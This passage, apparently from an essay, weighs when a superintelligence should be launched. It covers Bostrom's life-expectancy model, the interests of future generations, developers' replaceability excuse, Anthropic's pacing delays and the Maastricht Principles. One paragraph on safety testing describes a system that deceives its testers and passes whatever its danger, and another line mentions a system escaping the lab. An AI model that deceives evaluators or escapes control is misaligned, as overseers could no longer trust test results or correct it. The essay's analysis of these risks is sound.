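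The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which in a population of eight billion means 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are not old, so most of their deaths are decades away. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the same formula puts the best time to launch at a risk of about 6%, not 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But even someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live should be willing to wait considerably longer than Bostrom's figures imply.

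### Patients who need different dates

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everybody. Launching this year instead of next would not increase their life expectancy, as long as research is still reducing the risk. An 80-year-old might have a 5% chance of dying this year and, by the same formula, should want to launch when the risk is about 32%.

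A superintelligence would put old and young at risk at the same time, although the old often cannot wait and the young have more to lose. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that if we give priority to people who are worse off, we should launch earlier, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait. One could reply that a person who dies at 20 is worse off than one who dies at 80, because they have had far less life. Bostrom considers a view of this kind, on which about 70 years is a full life and more adds little. He thinks it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. That is a good reason to value the later years, but it does not explain why a young person should risk losing the earlier ones for someone else's sake.

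Waiting would lead to fewer deaths if something else kept people alive in the meantime. Suppose we knew that medicine would cut deaths from ageing by 90% in five years' time. Waiting 50 years would then lose about as many lives as waiting 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years at present rates. Bostrom gives a similar example but, as a reader objects, never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This omission matters because he says a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. He agrees that better cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would also be a reason to wait, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for it.

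### Research on the finished system

Researchers may learn much more once they have the actual system to study. In one version of the model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is then often between four and 16 months. He also finds that hurrying to reach this stage can be worthwhile. If the system would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and launch after 1.3 years.

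This advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. It also assumes that the unlaunched system cannot escape from the laboratory during the pause.

Bostrom adds safety tests in a further version. Developers don't know how dangerous the system is and consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance that it fails equals the remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the developers should lower their estimate to about 24%.

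A single pass is so reassuring in this model because very dangerous systems usually fail. But a system that can deceive its testers, one of Häggström's worries about existing safety tests, might pass however dangerous it was, and developers would then learn almost nothing from a pass. The general recommendation to launch when the evidence is good and wait when it is bad still holds, but developers need tests that a deceptive system cannot easily pass.

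### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. A commenter on Bostrom's paper uses this to construct a disturbing case. Suppose we could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97% today. The average person would then have

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is more than 40. If a lottery decided who survived, everybody's own life expectancy would rise by two years. The plan would still be monstrous.

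A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone does just as well by this measure, but it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the lottery would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild and have children. The commenter concludes that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the launch worse than the lottery, which almost everyone finds horrible.

Bostrom replies that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. His simplest model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models consider more factors. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. The lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

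His first reply is fair, but the commenter points out that the same problem arises in the later models at lower levels of risk. At a 19% risk, the corresponding lottery would kill about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest. The second reply identifies a real difference, since whoever runs the lottery intends the deaths and a developer does not. But a company that launches a superintelligence does more than allow progress to continue. Inequality seems a poor reason to prefer a gamble that would probably kill everybody.

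A stricter duty not to harm would not change the simplest calculation much. If we give double weight to the 40 years that each victim of a failed launch would lose, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. Someone who thinks a launch at that level of risk would be wrong has to object to the idea that a longer life expectancy is enough to justify it. Kamm's case of an ambulance that improves everyone's chances of survival but runs some people over suggests the same thing.

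Readers of Bostrom's paper also disagree about whether delay harms people. One calls slower medical progress a forgone benefit rather than a harm. This is true of a company that decides not to build something, since it only fails to help. But an official who locks a surgeon out of the operating theatre seems to harm the patient inside. A government that banned everyone from developing a life-saving technology would therefore need a stronger justification than a company that stopped voluntarily.

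### What living people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström admits that Bostrom has greatly influenced him but finds the support for rapid development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. His main objection is that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from one perspective, but Häggström regards this as a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

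Bostrom does say that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Studying the parts separately is fine. But he also writes, without this qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. A reader could easily take that for his overall judgement, so the criticism has some force.

Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. Still, Bostrom's calculation has to assume either that people share its values or that they are mistaken about their own interests. Häggström considers it unacceptably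 paternalistic to impose a large risk of death on people on the assumption that they are mistaken.

He then complains that the paper does not mention consent, and suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had partly answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still set out the tradeoffs to inform it. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it does not justify a company acting on the calculation before the patients have decided.

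Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom considers only their concern for other living people, and expects it to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, but the granddaughter might accept an earlier one for her grandmother's. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out, because they don't need to be saved from old age in the next few years.

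Another reader calculated how much concern for later generations would matter in Bostrom's model. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, living people do best for themselves by launching after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they give up only a tenth of this for later generations, they still have 1,008 years and can wait 11 years to launch. The longer wait cuts the risk of extinction by about two-thirds, from 19% at eight months to about 6%.

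### Adding future people

Suppose we now count future people for their own sake, and not just because living people care about them. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let

- *x* be the probability that launching a superintelligence causes extinction
- *b*<sub>0</sub> be the probability of extinction from other causes if nobody ever launches one
- *b*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of extinction from other causes after a successful launch
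- *V*<sub>0</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> be the values of a surviving future without and with superintelligence.

Launching is better than never launching if

(1 − *x*)(1 − *b*<sub>1</sub>)*V*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − *b*<sub>0</sub>)*V*<sub>0</sub>.

If *b*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, *b*<sub>1</sub> is 1%, and the two futures are equally good, then *x* must be below

1 − 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.09.

A superintelligence that removed most other dangers would be worth a risk of up to 9%, even if it did nothing else. If it also made the future ten times as good, perhaps because people lived much longer or settled other planets, the limit would rise to about 91%. Because future people have a great deal to gain from a superintelligence that works, considering their interests does not automatically strengthen the case against building one.

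The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If the future with superintelligence were only 10% *less* valuable than the future without it, never launching would be better even if *x* were zero. The future with superintelligence could be less valuable if people like Mira lived comfortably under systems that nobody could overrule. The formula is also based on an impersonal view of extinction, which counts the lives it prevents, and gives no value to machines that might replace us. Those who think extinction is bad only for its victims would have to leave out the prevented lives.

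Refusing to build advanced AI looks worse the longer we expect the refusal to last. If other dangers carried a 10% risk of extinction every century, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and about a 0.5% chance of surviving for 5,000. Unless people found some other way to reduce these dangers, refusing forever would probably only change the cause of extinction. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban. But even if launching now is better than never launching, launching in 20 years may be much safer.

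### Ten million years of delay

The loss from delay can look enormous if we count everyone who might live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. If each life lasted a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. With computers running human minds, the loss might be 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

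One might expect him to conclude that utilitarians should develop technology as fast as possible. He concludes instead that they should make it as safe as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a minute fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth as much as

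0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

of delay. The reasoning does not require such a long future. If humanity could last only 100,000 years at a constant level of well-being, one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 1,000 years.

This comparison counts only the time lost to delay, but waiting can be dangerous too. If other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, a ten-year wait adds about one percentage point of risk and cancels the benefit. Over ten million years, extinction would be practically certain. Bostrom's result therefore supports waiting only if waiting lowers the *total* risk of extinction, and the ten-million-year figure is no guide to how long we should wait.

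We can estimate a more realistic wait in the same way as for the living. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, that a successful superintelligence would end them, and that safety research removes 10% of the risk from AI each year. To give humanity the best chance of survival, we should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.01.

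Starting from 20%, that takes about 28 years. With the actual death rate, the best date for the living came after about 11 years, when the risk had fallen to 6%. Waiting another 17 years would let about a billion people die of ordinary causes and prevent only about 400 million expected deaths in a catastrophe. The longer wait is worthwhile only if the survival of later generations also matters.

Bostrom noted this disagreement in 2003. He wrote that those who want to maximise total well-being should always put safety before speed, but that those concerned with existing people must balance the risk of extinction against death from old age. If life extension were possible within existing people's lifetimes, the second group should put more emphasis on speed. His recent paper works out that remark in detail, so it is less of a change of mind than some of his critics suppose.

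Future people therefore give us a reason to be patient, but not to refuse forever to build advanced AI. Waiting helps only if research makes progress in the meantime. Otherwise the risk from AI stays the same while other dangers continue. A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to do it a little later. One remedy is to decide in advance what level of risk would be acceptable and what evidence would show that developers had reached it, instead of setting a date that people can keep postponing.

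### Whether future people are a detour

Häggström called longtermism "an impractical detour" because he thinks the danger to the living is reason enough to act. He is right when a company offers only a more useful product. A 10% risk of death takes four years of expected life from someone with 40 years left, and hardly any product is worth that.

The shortcut is less reliable against someone who offers the living another 1,400 years. They are going to die anyway, and many might reasonably accept a considerable risk to avoid it. Häggström himself, who says he cares about future generations, complains that Bostrom's paper leaves them out. He also has replies that do not depend on them, such as the lack of consent and his guess that the average person would refuse such a gamble. But the living could consent. If most of them were old or ill, they might vote to launch at a risk of 6% or even 19%,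 even though they knew research would soon make the risk much smaller. The main people with a reason to object would then be the young who lost the vote and those not yet alive to vote.

The argument for waiting also does not depend on imagining people a million years from now. The 28-year wait came from comparing a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction with the rate at which AI could become safer. If the aim is humanity's survival, the wait would be the same if humanity's future were worth a thousand times as much or a thousand times as little. Counting future people can simply mean that the living may not risk ending human history to receive a benefit sooner when their successors could receive it later at much less risk.

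## Who bears the duty when many developers are building

No single company decides whether the world launches a superintelligence now or waits 20 years. If one company holds back, its competitors may build much the same system a few months later, perhaps less carefully. A company could therefore accept that humanity ought to wait but deny any duty to stop, arguing that stopping would protect nobody.

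### The replaceability argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote of advanced AI that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given how much money and military power the technology could bring and the lack of any means of enforcement.

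His company, Anthropic (2026), built this reasoning into the third version of its safety policy, which it announced in February. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that what matters is the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so its claim is a forecast.

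How much a company could achieve by stopping depends on how far behind the others are. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese developers are seldom further behind them than six to 12 months. On those figures, one American company that stopped would postpone a dangerous system by a few months at most. This is less than most people hope for from a duty to future generations, but it is more than nothing. If the system was going to kill all eight billion people alive, a postponement of three months would give them

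8,000,000,000 × 0.25 = 2 billion

more years of life between them, as much as saving 50 million people who each have 40 years left.

The argument also assumes that competitors would take no notice. In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and thought that at best democracies might gain a few years by denying chips to their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that by September he had become convinced that developers must slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Responding favourably required little of them, but if leading developers are willing to discuss the technology's pace, it is not quite as unstoppable as the January essay claimed. Karpf also rejects the idea that anything about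 the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

Sometimes the excuse that stopping alone would achieve nothing is true only because every developer uses it. Suppose three companies could each build the system, and each would gladly stop if the other two did. Each can truthfully give this excuse, so all three build the system. If all three had stopped, it would not have been built.

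### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has his own victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

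If we ask only what difference each torturer makes, none of them seems to do anything wrong. Parfit concludes that this is the wrong question, or at least not the only one. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Advanced AI is less like the torture case than another of Parfit's, in which two people shoot him at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person makes him worse off, but Parfit says that they kill him together. He says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If three companies each release a system capable of killing everyone, that group consists of all three. A fourth company that did the same would join the group without reducing anyone else's guilt. A firm that sells scheduling software would not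 belong to it, because the others could have prevented the catastrophe without that firm.

Developers do not all act at the same moment, though. Suppose one company's system kills everyone in 2030, when its nearest rival was three months from finishing a system that would have done the same. Only the first company has killed anyone, and it can no more excuse itself by pointing to the rival than an arms trader can by pointing to a competitor who would have made the sale. It can say only that its victims lost three months of life instead of 40 years. That is true in a sense, but the same argument would not persuade a court trying someone for shooting a man on his way to the gallows.

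A leading company also makes a larger difference than a torturer does. Its releases show competitors what is possible, attract investment to the whole field and pressure other developers to hurry. So the claim that stopping would make no difference is a poor excuse, and often it is also false.

Parfit's principle is less helpful to a torturer who knows that the other 999 will never stop. Presumably he should still refuse to press the button. But suppose he could turn every machine down by a quarter if he stayed. The victims would then have good reason to want him to stay, and it is no longer obvious that he would be right to leave.

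### Three different duties

A developer who accepts that the companies are together doing something wrong might have any of three duties:

- not to take part
- to seek a joint halt
- to reduce the harm while taking part.

A company can do the last two at once, but it cannot do the last while refusing to take part. Much of the disagreement about what a conscientious developer should do is over which of these matters most.

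The case for not taking part does not depend on what the refusal achieves. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research further. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not for the other man's. Someone who gives special weight to the duty not to harm will probably agree with Williams. The people who would suffer from the weapons might not, since it makes no difference to them who does the research.

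A company can't excuse its failure to seek a joint halt by saying that others would build advanced AI in its place, because it can ask for a halt and help design one without stopping first. It could also promise publicly to stop on the day its main competitors do, provided that outsiders can verify the halt. If the competitors refuse, the promise would not put it at a disadvantage. A company that says it builds only because others would, but won't make such a promise, gives people reason to suspect it has other motives.

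Many of the people building AI want something like this. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the field. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, a more modest request than a halt. One signatory warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

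Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others can verify what it is doing. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They need government help to do this because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

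Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to set the pace of AI development. Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without their losing their commercial advantage. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that preserves each company's position. This is a reason to let governments decide the terms, but hardly a reason to reject the slowdown, since a proposal that benefits the person who makes it can still be right.

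### Whether a careful developer makes things safer

A company that wants to **reduce the harm while taking part** has to claim that the world is safer with it than without it, not just that it is replaceable. Amodei makes this claim about Anthropic. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices because they are competing for the same people. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

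This is in some tension with the replaceability argument. A company might have little influence over when others build a superintelligence but a great deal over how they build it. But if competitors copy Anthropic's precautions, it is harder to be sure they would ignore its decision to stop. One can fairly reply that a halt is far more expensive to copy than a hiring practice, though some of the precautions are expensive too.

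Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic starts two races, one to better safety and one to superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead by example from second place.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical version of the case for taking part. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when you build the system quickly, and only about a 60% chance when a competitor does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. As it stands, this treats the company as sure to finish first and ignores the effect it has on everyone else. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if a competitor finishes first while the company is in the race. Taking part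 lowers the overall risk only if

1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × *R* < 0.40, or *R* < 0.50.

If competitors copy the company's precautions and their risk falls from 40% to 30%, the overall risk with the company in the race is about 27%. If they cut corners to keep up and their risk rises to 55%, the overall risk is about 43%, and humanity would have been better off without the company. So whether the company's presence reduces the risk depends more on how competitors respond than on how careful the company is.

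To show that it reduces harm by taking part, a company would need evidence of several things:

- Independent testers find that its systems are safer than its competitors'.
- Competitors have adopted particular precautions because of it, and sooner than they otherwise would have.
- It has not hurried them by more than those precautions are worth.
- It gives up money or its lead when safety requires this, and outsiders can see that it has.

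The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead, and that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to its scheme for outside evaluators. But ABC News also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes some of the changes to the company's policy but expresses concern that other companies will use them as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

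Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so it would be unreasonable to demand proof that its participation makes AI development safer. But Anthropic profits from that claim, and many others could make it about themselves. Every developer thinks it is more careful than some other developer. If all of them join the race for that reason, they may create a danger that none of them would have created alone.

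Even a company that passes these tests has shown only that taking part is better than leaving. Humanity still faces a 27% risk in the favourable version of the calculation. If a joint halt would cut that risk to 2%, a company that settled for being the best of the competitors would have done much less than it should.

### Six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the closest thing yet to a test of how much one company can do alone. Pretraining was due to begin in November 2026 but will now start in January at the earliest. According to ABC News, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable and onto projects that include alignment.

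Anthropic's six-week delay does little to postpone dangerous AI, although Amodei calls it "very substantial" in so close a race. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay and got a median postponement of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one stage of training while the rest of its research continues. If the effects of such delays simply added up, gaining a year would take about 150 of them.

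Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

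| Measure | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
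| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

A rule that delays every model gains far more time than a single late start. But during each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, but even the 60-day rule would gain only about a third of a year. All these figures come from versions of the same model, so they do not confirm one another.

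Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day wait, he thinks the offer is more like 85 km/h, and that the driver must stop. If a runaway process took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

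The comparison represents the size of the offer fairly, but it includes only one car. In the AI case, several cars are heading for the edge, and everyone dies if any of them goes over. A driver who stops has at least not killed anyone, but the passengers are no safer unless the other drivers stop too.

A delay of two or three days could still be worthwhile. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, two and a half days of research lowers the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, which prevents over a million expected deaths among people now alive. About 425,000 people die of all causes in the same time, and a superintelligence could not have saved them all. The benefit disappears if researchers don't use the extra days, so what the reassigned employees achieve matters more than when pretraining starts.

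The delay may also have effects that no model of one company's research would capture. If competitors follow, or if legislators conclude that slowing down is possible, it will have achieved much more than a few days. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the delay may be for show, since a company that has just finished one round of training might have spent the next few weeks on other work anyway. Somebody replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a fraud. Evaluators with employee-level access would be a better safeguard. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but there is no sign so far that investors punished the company for its caution.

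### Proposals to stop everyone

If all the developers stop together, none of them can say that another would have built the system. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a joint halt. According to an AI-written summary quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their plan would concentrate and monitor the world's AI computing power under a treaty, outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, disable data centres that break the rules.

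The last part is the most controversial, but any serious ban needs a way to deal with countries that cheat or refuse to sign. A treaty that nobody enforces leaves the replaceability argument intact, because each country can say that others will cheat. But using force against a country that has not signed could start a war, which would certainly kill people, to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, will find force much easier to justify than someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

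National legislation is easier to enforce but covers fewer developers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would make criminals of people who build today's AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it, so a useful law has to prohibit some systems that are not yet dangerous. A broader ban would also prohibit more harmless and valuable systems.

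A law of this kind would keep American companies from using each other as an excuse, since all of them would have to stop, but they could still use China as one. One of Amodei's main reasons for thinking a pause undesirable is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the American lead is six to 12 months, a longer pause could give China the lead.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks alignment needs many years, and the United States is nowhere near far enough ahead to take that long by slowing down alone. Some agreement with China is therefore probably necessary, and he thinks an American pause would help show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to go ahead regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. The duty to stop, in his view,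 depends on what others do, but governments have to try to get others to stop too. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Much therefore depends on how long it takes to learn how to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, a country with a short lead can use part of that lead for safety work and still build advanced AI first. If it takes ten years, being first doesn't help, because whoever builds it will not know how to control it, and it would matter little to future people whether a democracy or a dictatorship had lost control.

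### The Maastricht Principles

Lawyers as well as philosophers ask what people owe to later generations, and lawyers have begun to write it down. The most detailed attempt is the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023). Experts in human rights law adopted the 36 principles in Maastricht on 3 February 2023, after almost six years of work. Some were current or former members of international human rights bodies, but they signed as experts, not on behalf of any government. The principles are not a treaty. Ararteko's *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights* calls them "soft law", meaning standards that do not bind anyone but may influence courts and legislators.

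The drafters say they are partly clarifying existing law and partly developing it. This makes the text hard to rely on, because a government that dislikes a principle can say that it goes beyond existing law. But the text is useful as a detailed account of what a legal duty to future people might contain, and several of its provisions bear on AI.

Under Principle 9, if there are reasonable grounds for concern that conduct may violate the rights of future generations, states must take all reasonable steps to avoid or minimise the harm. The burden of proof lies "in all circumstances" with those who want to go ahead, and it grows heavier as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. For an existential catastrophe, the burden is about as heavy as it can be. Hansson and Häggström asked for something similar on moral grounds.

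"In all circumstances" seems too strong. If a superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, people can also die because nobody built it, yet the principle puts no burden of proof on those who hold back. But it does place the burden sensibly in the dispute about replaceability. A company that wants to continue because stopping would make no difference would have to prove that claim rather than leave its critics to disprove it.

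Principle 16 requires states to refrain from conduct if they foresee, or ought to foresee, that it will "create or contribute to" a substantial risk of such violations. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is probably not substantial, and a 10% chance surely is, but the range between them is wide. The words "contribute to" matter more, because they mean that a state that helps to cause a risk cannot defend itself by saying that others would have caused it anyway. Parfit drew the same conclusion about his imagined case of two people who shoot him. Principle 9 likewise covers conduct that is dangerous "singly or in aggregate".

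Three further provisions are most relevant to the company's decision. Principle 17 lists ways states can violate the obligation in Principle 16, and item 17(m) concerns AI systems that threaten the rights of future generations. Principle 19 covers failures to protect future generations from what others do, and item 19(f) deals with research. Principle 25 covers companies and other non-state actors, which have their own duties and responsibilities. If a government let a company train a dangerous system, both could be at fault, and neither could pass all the blame to the other.

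The principles give reasons against a ban as well as for one. Restrictions for the sake of future generations must not take away the human rights of people alive now, so a government that banned a system able to cure heart disease would have to justify the ban to people with heart disease. Under Principle 15, a state's obligations do not permit it to violate the Charter of the United Nations, which restricts the use of force, so a government could not cite the principles to justify bombing another country's data centre.

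### Generations that "will exist"

Principle 1 defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist and who will inherit the Earth". In *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025), some of the drafters write that international law has no authoritative definition of future generations, and that present people can have obligations to later ones without knowing who they will be. We can describe them as a class, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. If we can reasonably foresee that an action of ours would deprive these residents of their fundamental rights, we owe it to them not to take it.

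The commentary cites Parfit on the non-identity problem here, but it answers an easier question. We can have duties to the people who will live in Mumbai in 2180 without knowing who they will be, as in the broken glass case. But our choices also affect who those people will be, and calling them "the residents of Mumbai" only hides that difficulty.

Extinction is a stranger case because the definition, read literally, covers only people who "will exist". If a superintelligence kills everyone in 2100, nobody lives in Mumbai in 2180, so no resident lacks any rights. The definition therefore protects the people who would have lived there from a system that would leave them poor and unfree, but not from one that prevents them from being born. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist, and the drafters have, perhaps unintentionally, sided with those who think nobody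 can.

Everyone born between now and 2100 will exist at some time, and a system that kills them violates their right to life. The commentary quotes a United Nations estimate that more than ten billion people will be born before the end of the century, so most of the victims of a catastrophe in 2100 would be future people in the sense of Principle 1. The definition leaves out only the people who would have been born after the catastrophe.

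Reading "will exist" as "can be expected to exist when the decision is made" might include them, but a company's duties to people would then weaken as it became more likely to prevent their existence, which would be strange. A company deciding in 2026 has good reason to expect that Mumbai will have residents in 2180, but if its own system might empty the city, that expectation depends on its decision.

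Other parts of the text may better support a duty to prevent extinction, because they don't require rights for individuals who are never born. The drafters describe each generation as a trustee of the Earth for those who come later, and a trustee who ensured that there would be no beneficiaries would fail in that role. They also include "groups and peoples" among future generations. A people can last for thousands of years as its members are born and die, so one could say that extinction harms existing peoples by ending them. The trustee idea resembles Jonas's view that we must ensure humanity continues, even though we do not owe this to the people who would otherwise never exist.

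Governments have so far agreed to much less. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024, but it is not legally binding. According to Basson and colleagues, it defines future generations similarly, as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, so it raises the same puzzle about extinction. Governments undertook to use the benefits of new and emerging technologies and to reduce the risks through effective governance. A government could keep that promise while banning superintelligence, or while helping its own companies to build one first.
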